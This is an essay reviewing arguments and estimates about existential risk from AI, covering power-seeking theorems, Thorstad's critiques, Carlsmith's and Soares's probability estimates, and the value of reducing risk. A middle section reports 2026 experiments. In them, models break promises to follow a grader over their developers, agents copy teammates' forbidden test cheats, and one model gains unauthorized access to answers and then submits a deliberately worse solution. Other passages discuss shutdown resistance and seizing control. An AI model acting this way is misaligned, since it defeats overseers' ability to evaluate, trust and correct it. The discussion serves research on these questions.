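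*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that writers slide from saying that intelligent AI could have hostile goals to treating this as likely. The orthogonality thesis is only that a highly intelligent system with terrible goals could exist, which leaves open how likely anyone is to build one. Several researchers have tried to show more than this possibility by proving theorems about what agents with arbitrary goals would do.

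### A theorem about keeping options open

The best-known of these theorems comes from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), by Turner, Smith and colleagues. They model a simplified world of states, such as positions in a maze. In each state, the agent chooses an action that takes it to another state. A reward function assigns each state a number, which the agent collects whenever it is in that state. An optimal agent follows a plan that collects the most reward over time.

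Suppose an agent stands at a starting point with three exits:

- The right exit leads through an entrance to a room with two spots. The agent can stay on either spot or move between them.
- The left exit leads through an entrance to a similar room, but there the agent can stay on only one of the spots. If it steps onto the other, it has to step back.
- The third exit is shutdown, a single state that the agent can never leave.

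The agent can't return to the start from anywhere.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state, roughly, as the reward that an optimal agent could expect to collect from that state on, averaged over many possible reward functions. Suppose that each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1 and that the agent is very patient. In this example, states that leave the agent more options have more power. In shutdown, the agent gets one random number forever, which averages 0.5. In the right room, it can get the better of two random numbers, which averages 0.67. The left room averages 0.58 because the agent can spend at most half its time on the second spot.

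These averages depend on how we draw the rewards, so Turner and colleagues prove a result that doesn't. If we rearrange any reward function's numbers among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the rearrangements favor going right over going left as the reverse. This is what they mean by saying that "most" reward functions favor keeping options open.

Thorstad illustrates this with an agent whose values are (3, 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 1, 1). Shutdown is worth 3, the starting point and the two entrances are worth 0, each spot in the left room is worth 2, and each spot in the right room is worth 1. This agent shuts itself down because nothing else is worth as much. If we swap the 3 with one of the 1s, the values become (1, 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 1, 3) and the agent goes right. If we swap the 3 with one of the 2s, the values become (2, 0, 0, 3, 2, 0, 1, 1) and it goes left.

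There are 1,680 different ways to assign these eight numbers to the eight states. For an agent that cares only about its average reward in the long run, they divide as follows:

| Destination | Power with random rewards | Arrangements that make it the single best choice |
|---|---|---|
| Right room | 0.67 | 681 |
| Left room | 0.58 | 417 |
| Shutdown | 0.50 | 321 |
| Tie for best | | 261 |

Shutdown is the single best choice in only about a fifth of the arrangements. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that agents that maximize average reward tend to avoid any single state they could never leave. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions would lead such an agent to avoid dying right away, even though few resemble the game's real scoring. The researchers infer that a real agent of this kind would generally stop people from deactivating it if it could, and they conjecture that very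 patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at everyone else's expense.

### Thorstad's three challenges

Thorstad does not dispute the mathematics. He asks what it has to do with a catastrophe.

He calls his first objection premise shifting. The argument from power-seeking needs to show that AI agents would want enough power to disempower humanity, but the theorem is about avoiding shutdown. Resistance to shutdown bears on a different question, whether people could switch off a system that was already trying to take over. The theorem's notion of power doesn't show that agents would want to disempower humanity either. An agent has more power in this sense if it is better placed to achieve its goals, whatever they are, and its goal might be to benefit humanity or save the whales.

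This objection shows that the theorem does not prove catastrophe. Turner and colleagues themselves present the step to accumulating resources as a conjecture, and say they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking would disempower other agents. But shutdown resistance matters for mild misalignment as well as for attempted takeovers. Developers expect to correct a slightly misaligned system by switching it off and retraining it. If the system can prevent that, a small mistake in its goals may last much longer and do more harm.

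The second objection is about threat durability, or whether a danger would survive easy technical fixes. Thorstad proposes replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between freely but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that going there is optimal for most reward functions. For example, suppose Dreamland has 97 states where the agent can stay, the two rooms together have three, and all rewards are random. The agent's best choice will then be in Dreamland about 97% of the time.

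If Turner and colleagues accept this result, the danger is easy to fix. They could reply that a sophisticated agent would see all these states as much the same and value them about equally. Thorstad agrees, but then counting states is also a poor guide to what an agent would do about shutdown.

The second reply is the natural one, and it undermines the counting but leaves Bostrom's informal reasoning mostly intact. An agent with a goal in the outside world will usually do worse if it is switched off, and just as badly if it spends its time counting sheep. But this reasoning assumes that the agent has such a goal, and a theorem about all possible reward functions was supposed to make such assumptions unnecessary.

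Thorstad's last objection, motivational inertness, is his most fundamental. Possible rearrangements of an agent's values don't affect what it does, because it acts on the values it has. To draw a conclusion about real systems, we would have to assume that an agent that accepts shutdown could easily have turned out to resist it. Thorstad compares this to his own choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the numbers describes someone who prefers robbery, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have become that person. If we add blackmail and murder to the options, the share of rearrangements that rank a crime first rises from half to three quarters, but listing more crimes doesn't make anyone more likely to commit one.

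Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this. They note that some rearrangements may be more likely than others in practice, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though they add that this may be hard. The answer therefore depends on what training produces. Thorstad thinks that a superintelligent agent, even one with far from perfect training data, would reliably conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. His objection to the theorem does not establish this, so he needs separate evidence for it.

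### Turner's second thoughts

Turner now agrees with much of the criticism. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) writes, "I personally misdirected thousands of hours on proving power-seeking theorems." Turner blames the common idea that reinforcement learning produces systems that try to maximize their reward. Turner says that, in practice, reward controls how strongly each experience changes the network. A theorem about agents that maximize reward may therefore reveal little about the systems that training produces.

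Turner also criticizes a related argument that AI systems will probably scheme against their developers because there are more possible schemers than non-schemers. In the essay's example, researchers trained a network on 992 four-digit addition problems. There are 100 million such problems, and nearly every function that gets those 992 right gets most of the others wrong. The same counting argument implies that the network would fail on new problems, but networks like this learn to generalize. The example gives experimental support to Thorstad's point about motivational inertness.

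The theorems are still mathematically correct, and Turner's change of mind has limits. The essay does not cover systems that developers deliberately train to be autonomous agents. Turner still worries about people building such agents and giving them large projects, about governments misusing AI, and about competitive pressure to automate economic decisions. That exclusion matters more now than in early 2024, because developers have since put great effort into training models to act as agents.

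### What random goals would predict

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds that agents with random desires would be biased toward leaving less to chance, preserving their current desires and keeping their options open. He does not find a bias toward taking power over people. He also suggests that disempowering people could reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with.

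The bias toward preserving desires is less reassuring, since an agent that wants to keep its desires has a reason to resist retraining. But Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that a rational agent need not preserve its goals. Bostrom's argument also relies on some account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, doubts that the leading accounts support the conclusion that AI agents would be dangerous.

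If "power" means the ability to achieve your ends without sacrificing anything, the convergence claim is true by definition, but uninformative. Tarsney quotes Gallow's warning about this and looks for a definition that does not mention the agent's own ends. On his account, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities for those outcomes.

Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals is more likely to take one path than another if the first lets it do everything the second does and more. If the first path widens the agent's range of options in every direction, the agent is practically certain to take it. Survival fits this pattern fairly well, since a surviving agent could usually, by doing nothing, get the same results as if it had been destroyed.

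Real choices usually involve trade-offs, and there the claim says much less. Imagine ten possible outcomes and two kinds of influence over them. With the first, the agent can rule out any one outcome, and the other nine become equally likely. With the second, it can raise any one outcome's probability to 3/12, and each of the others gets 1/12. Which is better depends on the agent:

| Agent | Value of ruling one outcome out | Value of making one outcome likelier |
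|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: nine outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 11/12 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, nine worth 0 | 1/9 | 3/12 |

Tarsney proves that any ranking of all possible situations by "power" will sometimes fail to predict the choices of agents whose goals we don't know.

He makes an important exception for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No other position would let an agent do better by its own standards, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. An agent with a good chance of getting it would be tempted to try unless the attempt required great sacrifices or the agent already expected to do very well without it. The convergence claim would predict much less in a world of many rivals, where pursuing power is risky and nobody can hope to get close to absolute power.

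This seems the best reply to Thorstad's example of the bank, because it identifies when an agent is most likely to want what would be useful to it. People are rarely offered unlimited power, so their ordinary restraint about money may be a poor guide to how an agent would respond to such an offer. But the reply still depends on the assumption that we know nothing about the agent's goals. Tarsney does not claim that real AI systems will have anything like random goals, and he is unsure whether it will be hard to train the dangerous tendencies out of them.

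### Losing power without a catastrophe

One agent can gain power without another losing it. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would each accept any topping another suggested, so every one of them has absolute power over the pizza. Power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and refuse to defer to one another, as would probably happen between humans and an AI system with very different goals.

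Even then, the outcome might not be an existential catastrophe. Thorstad reports that Bales distinguishes three notions of disempowerment and argues that disempowerment in many of these senses could fall well short of one. For instance, AI systems might make most of the major decisions while people stayed safe, prosperous and free to live as they liked. Some would still consider that a terrible loss, because humanity would no longer be in charge of its future, while others would see it as similar to living under a competent government that nobody can vote out. Bales's argument targets the last of Carlsmith's six claims, so someone could accept it and still expect AI systems to take control.

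### Understanding what people want

The informal case for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit starts with the ways training goes wrong. Developers can't write down everything people care about, so they reward something simpler. One agent, rewarded for minimizing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, learned to put a bucket over its head. Goals can also carry over badly to new situations. An agent that had learned to open chests with keys began to collect keys for their own sake, and it ignored the chests where keys were plentiful. In Stuart Russell's thought experiment, people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it gives everyone alive tumors to test more treatments.

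Thorstad thinks these examples show only mild misalignment in simple systems. A catastrophe would require much worse misalignment, in which an agent cared far too little about human disempowerment or valued something else so much that an achievable amount of it outweighed the loss. He doubts that systems with a good grasp of language and morality would turn out that way. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to suppose that it was superintelligent and that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It suggested sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumors, it refused, explaining that the aim was to save lives and prevent suffering.

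The chat is decent evidence against one old fear, that a machine would follow instructions too literally, with disastrous results, because it didn't understand what people meant. Today's language models usually do understand. But GPT-4o was answering a question about an imaginary case, where it had no laboratory and nothing to gain from giving anyone a tumor. Someone who intended harm could give the same answer. Thorstad's conclusion depends on a link between understanding what people want and doing it, and two studies from 2026 tested that link.

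### Experiments on misbehavior in 2026

During training, an automated grader scores what a model does. The grader usually rewards what the developers want, so watching a model's behavior does not reveal whether it is following the grader or the developers. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to tell. They took partly trained versions of OpenAI's o3 from a run that included no safety training and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other on documents with these preferences reversed. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

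| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the documents said the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when they said the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version mostly did what it had learned the grader would reward, even when that meant going against the developers. It often made this choice explicitly in its written reasoning, so misunderstanding the developers' wishes does not explain the result. The same tendency grew over training in tests of harmless coding habits, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. In a separate experiment, Højmark and colleagues studied a different OpenAI model that had been trained to cheat on tests. Its behavior shifted toward the grader's preferences by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified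 model.

These results also make Turner's essay look dated in one respect. Turner wrote in 2024 that nobody had ever used reinforcement learning to train a system that intentionally seeks to maximize reward, but the later o3 versions come close to being such systems. They also provide the kind of evidence that Thorstad asks for in his third objection, since they show what training produces instead of counting what it might have produced. This evidence does not support his optimism, because more training made the models more sensitive to their grader, and their ability to understand instructions did not prevent it.

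The study covers only coding tasks and beliefs that the researchers implanted, and the versions of o3 without safety training are not the one OpenAI released. But there are signs of similar behavior elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that its Claude Mythos model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious.

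Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied released models working in teams. In 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, Vaid set programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. Correct code failed that test, and agents could pass it only by cheating in a way the instructions forbade. Working alone, 7% of agents cheated in the first experiment. In teams, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

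Even when an AI reviewer rejected nearly all the cheats, 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing one. Warnings from honest teammates helped more. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 did so after one warning about the faulty test and the rule, and only 2 after a second warning.

The agents may have been trying to work out what the rules were. Many wrote that past acceptance suggested the approach was allowed. When the instructions said that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated, though they had seen no teammate's work. Without that sentence, only 4 of 68 agents in teams with an empty record cheated. This looks more like an employee padding expenses because colleagues do than like indifference to rules. Thorstad says that he too would sometimes compromise his scruples, though he would not abandon them for a great gain.

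The results also varied a good deal between models and settings. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rate fell to 39%. In the largest networks, all 3,055 agents that went on to a second problem followed the rule.

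Both studies support a modest version of Goal Pursuit. Some agents pursue a passing grade in ways that their instructions or developers forbid, even though they understand what people asked of them. Neither study offered the agents any power over people, so neither provides much evidence about Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Højmark and colleagues suggest that the two may be connected, because a model that cares about its scores might, in the extreme case, try to seize control of the scoring. Their experiments did not test this, and controlling a grading program is a far more limited goal than disempowering humanity.

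The larger claim would be hard to test directly. If Tarsney is right, instrumental convergence is most predictive of how agents behave when they have a real chance of gaining nearly absolute power. No AI system has yet had that chance, and researchers could not safely give one that chance to see what it would do.

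## How probabilities of AI catastrophe are reached

No one can test in advance whether AI will permanently take power from humanity, so every published probability relies on someone's judgment. Carlsmith's 2021 report is unusual because it shows how he reached his estimate. He assigned a probability to each of six claims about the period up to 2070, assuming each time that the earlier claims were true, and multiplied the probabilities.

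| Premise | What has to be true by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | People can affordably build highly capable AI that makes plans and understands power | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Difficulty | It is much harder to build a version that won't seek power in unintended ways than one that will but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
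| Damage | Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment | This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

### Where Carlsmith's numbers come from

The 65% for Feasibility is Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress, which he does not defend in the report. He invites readers who disagree to use a different number. He sets Incentives at 80% because many valuable tasks seem to require planning, though he allows that the world might instead rely on collections of specialized systems.

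He was least sure about Difficulty. He expected it to be very hard to build a system that would not seek power under any circumstances. But a system only has to behave well in the circumstances it meets, and developers can limit those. He also thought that ordinary testing would expose many problems, and that a system would hide its aims only if it had particular incentives to do so.

Carlsmith thinks somebody will probably use unsafe but tempting systems if they exist, because some companies and governments are less careful than others. He leaves a 35% chance that the damage stays below a trillion dollars, mainly because he expects smaller accidents to come first and give people time to react. He gives Disempowerment only 40%, because a trillion dollars of damage, about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, is far short of the end of human control. He admits he hasn't thought very much about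 the 95% he gives Catastrophe.

Modest changes to these numbers have a large combined effect. Raising each of the first five by ten percentage points increases the total from 5.1% to 12.0%, and lowering each by ten points reduces it to 1.8%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values of his own, he got totals of roughly 1% to 40%. He says his main estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

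Carlsmith raised his total above 10% in May 2022 without giving new figures for the separate premises. Later events would justify some increase. Feasibility and Incentives both look much more likely in late 2026 than in 2021, now that leading companies sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks. With both at 100% and the other four premises unchanged, the total is 9.9%.

Carlsmith also doubts his estimate for two general reasons. His story describes a very specific future, and such stories usually turn out to be wrong. Also, most of the people he discusses the subject with are friends and colleagues who already worry about it. He tried to allow for both problems but found it hard to know how.

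### What Thorstad finds missing

Thorstad reviewed Carlsmith's report in "Exaggerating the risks", then pursued one of its premises, Difficulty, in his academic work. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, he points out that defenders of Difficulty appeal to instrumental convergence, which he thinks shows at most that power would be useful to AI agents, not that they would pursue it.

Another of Carlsmith's arguments for Difficulty is that developers pick systems that score well on measurable behavior, but neither understand nor directly control the objectives those systems end up with. This is a good reason to expect some wrong goals. But a wrong goal leads to power-seeking only if something like instrumental convergence is true, so Thorstad's objection still matters. Because the premises' probabilities are multiplied together, cutting Difficulty alone from 40% to 4%, for example,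 would reduce the total to about 0.5%.

Thorstad said in an interview on the podcast Bio(un)ethical that one kind of evidence he wants is a record of similar events. Many species survive for millions of years, which is hard to reconcile with a 10% or 20% risk of extinction per century. He could name only one mammal that a disease had wiped out, a species of rat confined to a single island. He also wants detailed arguments that experts have examined, and he reminds effective altruists that they used to ask charities for randomized trials before giving them money.

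The record of other species is a good guide to the risks from disease and climate, which other species have also faced. It is a weaker guide to the risk from AI, because no other species has built machines that might outperform it. Randomized trials of human extinction are also impossible. Thorstad's request for detailed arguments is easier to meet, and Carlsmith partly met it.

Thorstad's distrust also extends to forecasting itself. He treats a forecast as the sum of three things:

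forecast = truth + random noise + shared bias

The harder something is to predict, the noisier the forecasts. Suppose that real differences in risk account for a tenth of the variation among forecasts, and noise for the rest. In the standard statistical model, someone who hears a new forecast should then move their own estimate only a tenth of the way toward it. Bias adds to the problem because it doesn't cancel out when people in the same community compare their estimates. Thorstad sees signs of this bias when effective altruists all change their estimates of the biggest extinction risks at the same time, by orders of magnitude. He is reluctant to publish forecasts of his own because he thinks people would take them too seriously.

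### Why the same evidence leaves people far apart

In the same interview, Thorstad said that "all of the disagreement is about priors," meaning the probabilities people start with before they look at the evidence. He said that when he talks with effective altruists, they usually agree within an hour that there isn't much evidence for the largest claims. He then concludes that the claims are probably false, while they still find them plausible.

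People who agree on how strong a piece of evidence is can still disagree widely about the probability of catastrophe if they started from different probabilities. Suppose two people accept evidence that multiplies the odds of catastrophe by ten. If the first began at 1 in 10,000 and the second at 10%, they are now at about 1 in 1,000 and 53%. The second still thinks catastrophe is about 500 times as likely as the first does.

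Thorstad likes the rule that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but when the hosts, Leah Pierson and Sophie Gibert, asked what makes a claim extraordinary, he said he means implausible. That makes the rule of little use against someone who finds the claim plausible. The hosts also pointed out that someone in 1750 who predicted moon landings and the end of smallpox would have sounded absurd and had almost no evidence. Thorstad accepted that such predictions sometimes come true, but asked how often people who think they have found a true one are wrong.

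One way to assess these probabilities is to check the track record of the people who give them. The hosts gave effective altruists credit for worrying about pandemics before COVID-19 and about AI before most other people did. Thorstad replied that their distinctive prediction was of pandemics and AI that could end humanity, and neither has happened. He added that some of the same people had once expected tiny self-replicating machines to destroy the world. The lack of a catastrophe so far is only weak evidence against their predictions, though, because anyone who predicts a catastrophe this century also expects most years to pass without one.

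### Soares's objection that the estimate is too low

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, reviewed Carlsmith's report. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares (2021) agreed that the risk was at least 5% but thought it was far higher. He used a shorter, three-premise version of the argument from Carlsmith's appendix.

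| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| Highly capable planning AI is possible and affordable | 65% | 85% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 35% | 95% |
| Unsafe systems in use cause an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% |
| Product | 4.6% | 77% |

Soares's total probability of catastrophe is about 17 times Carlsmith's. They differ by a factor of only 1.3 on when the technology will arrive, 2.7 on how hard it will be to make AI safe, and 4.8 on whether unsafe systems would cause a catastrophe.

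Soares expects few useful warnings, because he thinks an AI system able to do a trillion dollars of damage would be close to being able to kill everyone. He also expects people to waste any warning they get. He predicted that governments wouldn't ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though COVID-19 cost around ten trillion dollars. Carlsmith found that example fairly compelling, but he pointed to the strong public reaction to much smaller nuclear accidents such as Chernobyl. He thought that if an AI system killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, countries might ban AI research and threaten to bomb one another's computing centers. He was also considering a higher probability for Disempowerment, because people may already be unable to regain control in a world that suffers a trillion dollars of damage.

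### Whether multiplying stages biases the answer

Soares also criticized the method, arguing that people who try to look reasonably uncertain give each stage a probability of around 50%. Six such stages multiply to about 1.6%, and three multiply to 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares suspected that the number of stages had produced it. He calls this the multi-stage fallacy.

Multiplying the probabilities is valid as long as each one is conditional on all the premises before it, but people find it hard to estimate probabilities this way. If the first three premises have come true, for example, we have probably learned that some underlying cause, such as careless governments or very rapid progress, makes the later ones more likely too. Someone who overlooks this will set the later probabilities too low.

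Multiplying probabilities can also make survival look unlikely. Soares imagines an argument that humanity will survive only if it has at least twenty years to prepare, the technical problem turns out to be fairly easy, and researchers take safety seriously. If these conditions have probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is 22.5%. Carlsmith replied that people might survive without all three, so the conclusion depends mostly on whether the conditions are necessary. He thought multiplying was appropriate when a claim does require many separate things to be true, such as a prediction that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning. He also thought that three premises were about the minimum for an AI risk argument, and too few to make the probability artificially low.

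Soares's numbers suggest that the fallacy explains little of the gap. When he filled in all six stages, he got about 69%, so doubling the number of stages lowered his estimate by eight percentage points. He had the fallacy in mind, though, and the estimate of someone less alert to it might fall further. Carlsmith's long and short versions both give about 5%, but their agreement isn't an independent check, because he adjusted his numbers to be consistent.

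The argument has no single correct set of stages. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides it differently, and includes the claim that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are still in training. The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog divided the case for AI catastrophe into five stages and reached a very optimistic conclusion. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* made much the same objection to this use of stages as Soares had.

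In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates argues that people are too worried because they mishandle uncertainty, and that formally accounting for the uncertainty in each step makes low-risk worlds more likely than people think. Suppose an estimate multiplies six probabilities, each equally likely to be 30% or 90%, independently of the others. Each averages 60%, and their product averages 4.7%. But the product is below that average in about two thirds of the possible cases, and its median is only 2.0%, because a few very dangerous cases pull the average up.

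This point is useful for judging what kind of world we probably live in, but it gives less reason to change priorities, because expected value depends on the average probability, which is 4.7% with or without the extra analysis. If the steps share a common cause, as Soares believes, the average is higher.

### What the spread shows

The same three premises have produced estimates of 5% and 77%, so accepting the structure of the argument does little to determine the answer. The spread doesn't show that the truth lies in the middle, or that the risk is small. Splitting the argument into premises is useful mainly because it shows where two people disagree, which their final estimates alone would not.

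Waiting would settle the disagreement between Carlsmith and Soares only slowly. If we spread the risk evenly over the 49 years to 2070, which neither of them would do, Carlsmith's 5% is about 0.1% a year and Soares's 77% is about 3% a year. A year without a catastrophe is then only 3% more likely on Carlsmith's view than on Soares's.

The difference between the two hardly matters for Greaves and MacAskill's argument, which assumes a risk of 0.1% over a century, a tenth of Carlsmith's lowest total. Thorstad is the critic whose numbers might affect the argument. Ord puts existential risk from all sources at about one in six over the next century, and Thorstad has said that if he had to choose a number, his would be a couple of orders of magnitude lower, or roughly one in 600 (0.17%). Anyone who thinks AI is only a small part of that total will put its risk below Greaves and MacAskill's figure,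 though perhaps not far enough below to overturn their argument, given its enormous margin.

### Regression to the inscrutable

Thorstad uses the term "regression to the inscrutable" for effective altruists' tendency to "place increasing confidence in the least evidentially and scientifically tractable risks." They looked closely at asteroids, supervolcanoes, climate change and nuclear war, and concluded that none was likely to end humanity. Most of their remaining concern moved to AI and engineered pandemics, where there is much less evidence to examine.

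Effective altruists have noticed the same pattern. Ord himself describes the case for AI risk as the most speculative of the major cases in *The Precipice*. But some of them think sensible people would produce this pattern. Suppose we start with a 10% credence in some danger, and careful study would lower it to 1% nine times out of ten and raise it to 91% the other time, for an average of 10%. If we can't study the danger, we should stay at 10%, even though we expect that studying it would probably reassure us. A community that reasons this way will therefore worry most about the dangers it understands least.

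Pierson and Gibert replied to Thorstad in a similar way. They said that if the risks we can check turn out to be low, any remaining concern should be about the risks we can't check. Thorstad agreed, but he thinks our estimate of the total risk should also fall. He argued that when the more plausible stories of extinction failed, that was a reason to lower the probability of the less plausible ones too.

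He is right if the same people used the same habits of thought to estimate the danger from climate change and from AI, because overestimating one would then be evidence that they overestimated the other. The inference is weaker where the dangers work differently. People survive climate change partly because they can adapt faster than the climate changes, and that advantage might disappear against an AI that also plans and adapts.

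Uncertainty can also raise a low estimate. Suppose an analysis puts a risk at one in a million, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the analysis contains a serious mistake, in which case the risk would be 1%. The possibility of a mistake alone adds one in 100,000, ten times the original estimate. So a risk that is hard to check may still be large, though it doesn't follow that any particular one is. If the reasoning above had started with a credence of 0.01% instead of 10%, it would have left us at 0.01%.

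AI has also become easier to understand. In 2021 Carlsmith could only guess how training would shape the aims of capable systems, but researchers can now test part of that question on real systems. These experiments provide more evidence about how hard alignment is (Difficulty) than about whether misaligned systems would disempower humanity (Disempowerment).

### AI 2027 and the forecasts that followed

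In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Whether it then kills everyone depends on what governments do. The group drew on trends, war games, expert feedback and experience at OpenAI. Manuel, who shared the scenario on the Effective Altruism Forum, knew of no better-researched report on a plausible disaster from advanced AI.

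In October 2025, Thorstad told Into AI Safety he was disheartened that serious people had packaged their work to go viral, bringing in a blogger to write the story. He said that few readers would get past the homepage, and that when he looked for the research behind the story, it was often missing or not good enough to establish the conclusions. He spoke in general terms and didn't go through particular errors.

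A vivid scenario can make one possible year seem like the expected one. A model that the AI Futures Project updated in mid-2025 put the median arrival of superhuman AI programmers at 2029 or 2030, with a 25–40% chance by the end of 2027. The group has since revised its forecasts several times. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for programming. In its next update, the group shortened its forecasts slightly and reported better models and evidence.

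The group's AI Futures Model originally predicted the arrival of automated coders from METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. This is some of the evidence that Thorstad found missing, because it comes from tests of real systems rather than a story. It doesn't meet his requirement that experts review such work for a journal, and how well long test tasks represent the work of a whole engineering team is still debatable. But these forecasts are easier to check than Carlsmith's, because mid-2028 is less than two years away.

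The updates are much weaker evidence of catastrophe. A forecast of what AI will be able to do bears mainly on Feasibility, and raising that premise from 65% to 100% raises Carlsmith's original total only from 5.1% to 7.9%. Early arrival could also raise the probabilities of the later premises by leaving less time to prepare. Soares told Carlsmith that he would give humanity much better odds if artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, came after 2070. The new dates should alarm anyone who shares that view, but a reader who agrees with Thorstad about Difficulty can accept them all and still expect no catastrophe.

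## Whether a higher risk makes reducing it more valuable

Thorstad (2023) argues in *High risk, low reward* that, contrary to what seems natural, people who think catastrophe is more likely have less reason to spend money on preventing it if they expect the danger to stay high. If humanity faces a large risk in every century, it probably won't last long, so getting through this century gains less.

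Thorstad's argument covers all existential risks, not only AI. He directs it at people who believe both that existential risk is very high and that reducing it is astronomically valuable. He uses a round figure of 20% risk per century. This is close to Ord's one in six and to the median estimate among participants at a 2008 Oxford conference, who put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 19%.

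### When every century is equally dangerous

The model he starts from is Ord's own. Every century that humanity survives is worth the same amount, v. The risk of extinction is r in every century, and nothing of value happens after extinction. The chance of surviving two centuries is then (1 − r)², the chance of surviving three is (1 − r)³, and so on. Adding up all future centuries gives

value of the future = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

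At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose that an action removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later centuries as they were. It raises the chance of surviving this century by f × r. Surviving this century is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for everything after it, which comes to v/r. So

gain = f·r × v/r = f·v.

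The level of risk cancels out, so cutting it by a tenth is worth 0.1v whether it starts at 20% or 2%. At 20%, the cut removes two percentage points of risk to a future worth five centuries. At 2%, it removes only a fifth of a point, but the future at stake is worth fifty centuries. Even an action that removed all of this century's risk would add only v, the value of one century.

If we measure the cut in percentage points, a cut of a given size is worth less at the higher levels of risk that pessimists accept. A cut of 0.1 percentage points is worth 0.5v when the risk is 0.2%, but only 0.005v when it is 20%.

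One century of human life is still worth a great deal. Suppose it is worth ten billion lives and the total risk is 20% in every century. Surviving this century is then worth 50 billion lives. Greaves and MacAskill assume that a billion dollars of AI safety spending lowers the probability of catastrophe by one in 100,000, so it would save an expected 500,000 lives. The same money would save 250,000 lives if spent on bednets at $4,000 a life. AI safety spending remains twice as good as bednets, but it was 4,000 times as good in Greaves and MacAskill's calculation, which used 10^14 future people.

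At Thorstad's own rough figure of one in 600, the same calculation makes AI safety 240 times as good as bednets. So a critic who says only that the danger is small may strengthen the case for reducing it. To avoid this, the critic must add that a small danger is harder to reduce by the same number of percentage points, which may well be true.

### Better centuries and wider protection

Future centuries might be worth more than ours, because more people could live in them, for longer and in better conditions. *High risk, low reward* therefore tests several kinds of growth in value. With linear growth, the tenth century from now is worth 10v, with quadratic growth 100v, and with cubic growth 1,000v. Growth would be roughly cubic if people settled space at a steady speed in all directions. The table gives the gain from removing a tenth of this century's risk.

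| Growth in value | Risk of 20% per century | Risk of 2% | Risk of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear | 0.5v | 5v | 50v |
| Quadratic | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v |
| Cubic | 60.5v | 73,505v | about 75 million v |

Growth raises the gain for everyone, but it helps optimists far more, because they expect to be around for the valuable centuries.

Exponential growth could overturn the result. If the risk is 20% per century, the value of the future becomes infinite when each century is worth 25% more than the last, or only about 0.22% more each year. Thorstad replies that nothing grows exponentially forever. If income per person rose by 2.1% a year from $12,000, it would pass 10^100 dollars within 110 centuries. He adds that wealth isn't the same as value, since Elon Musk is a million times richer than Thorstad but not a million times better off.

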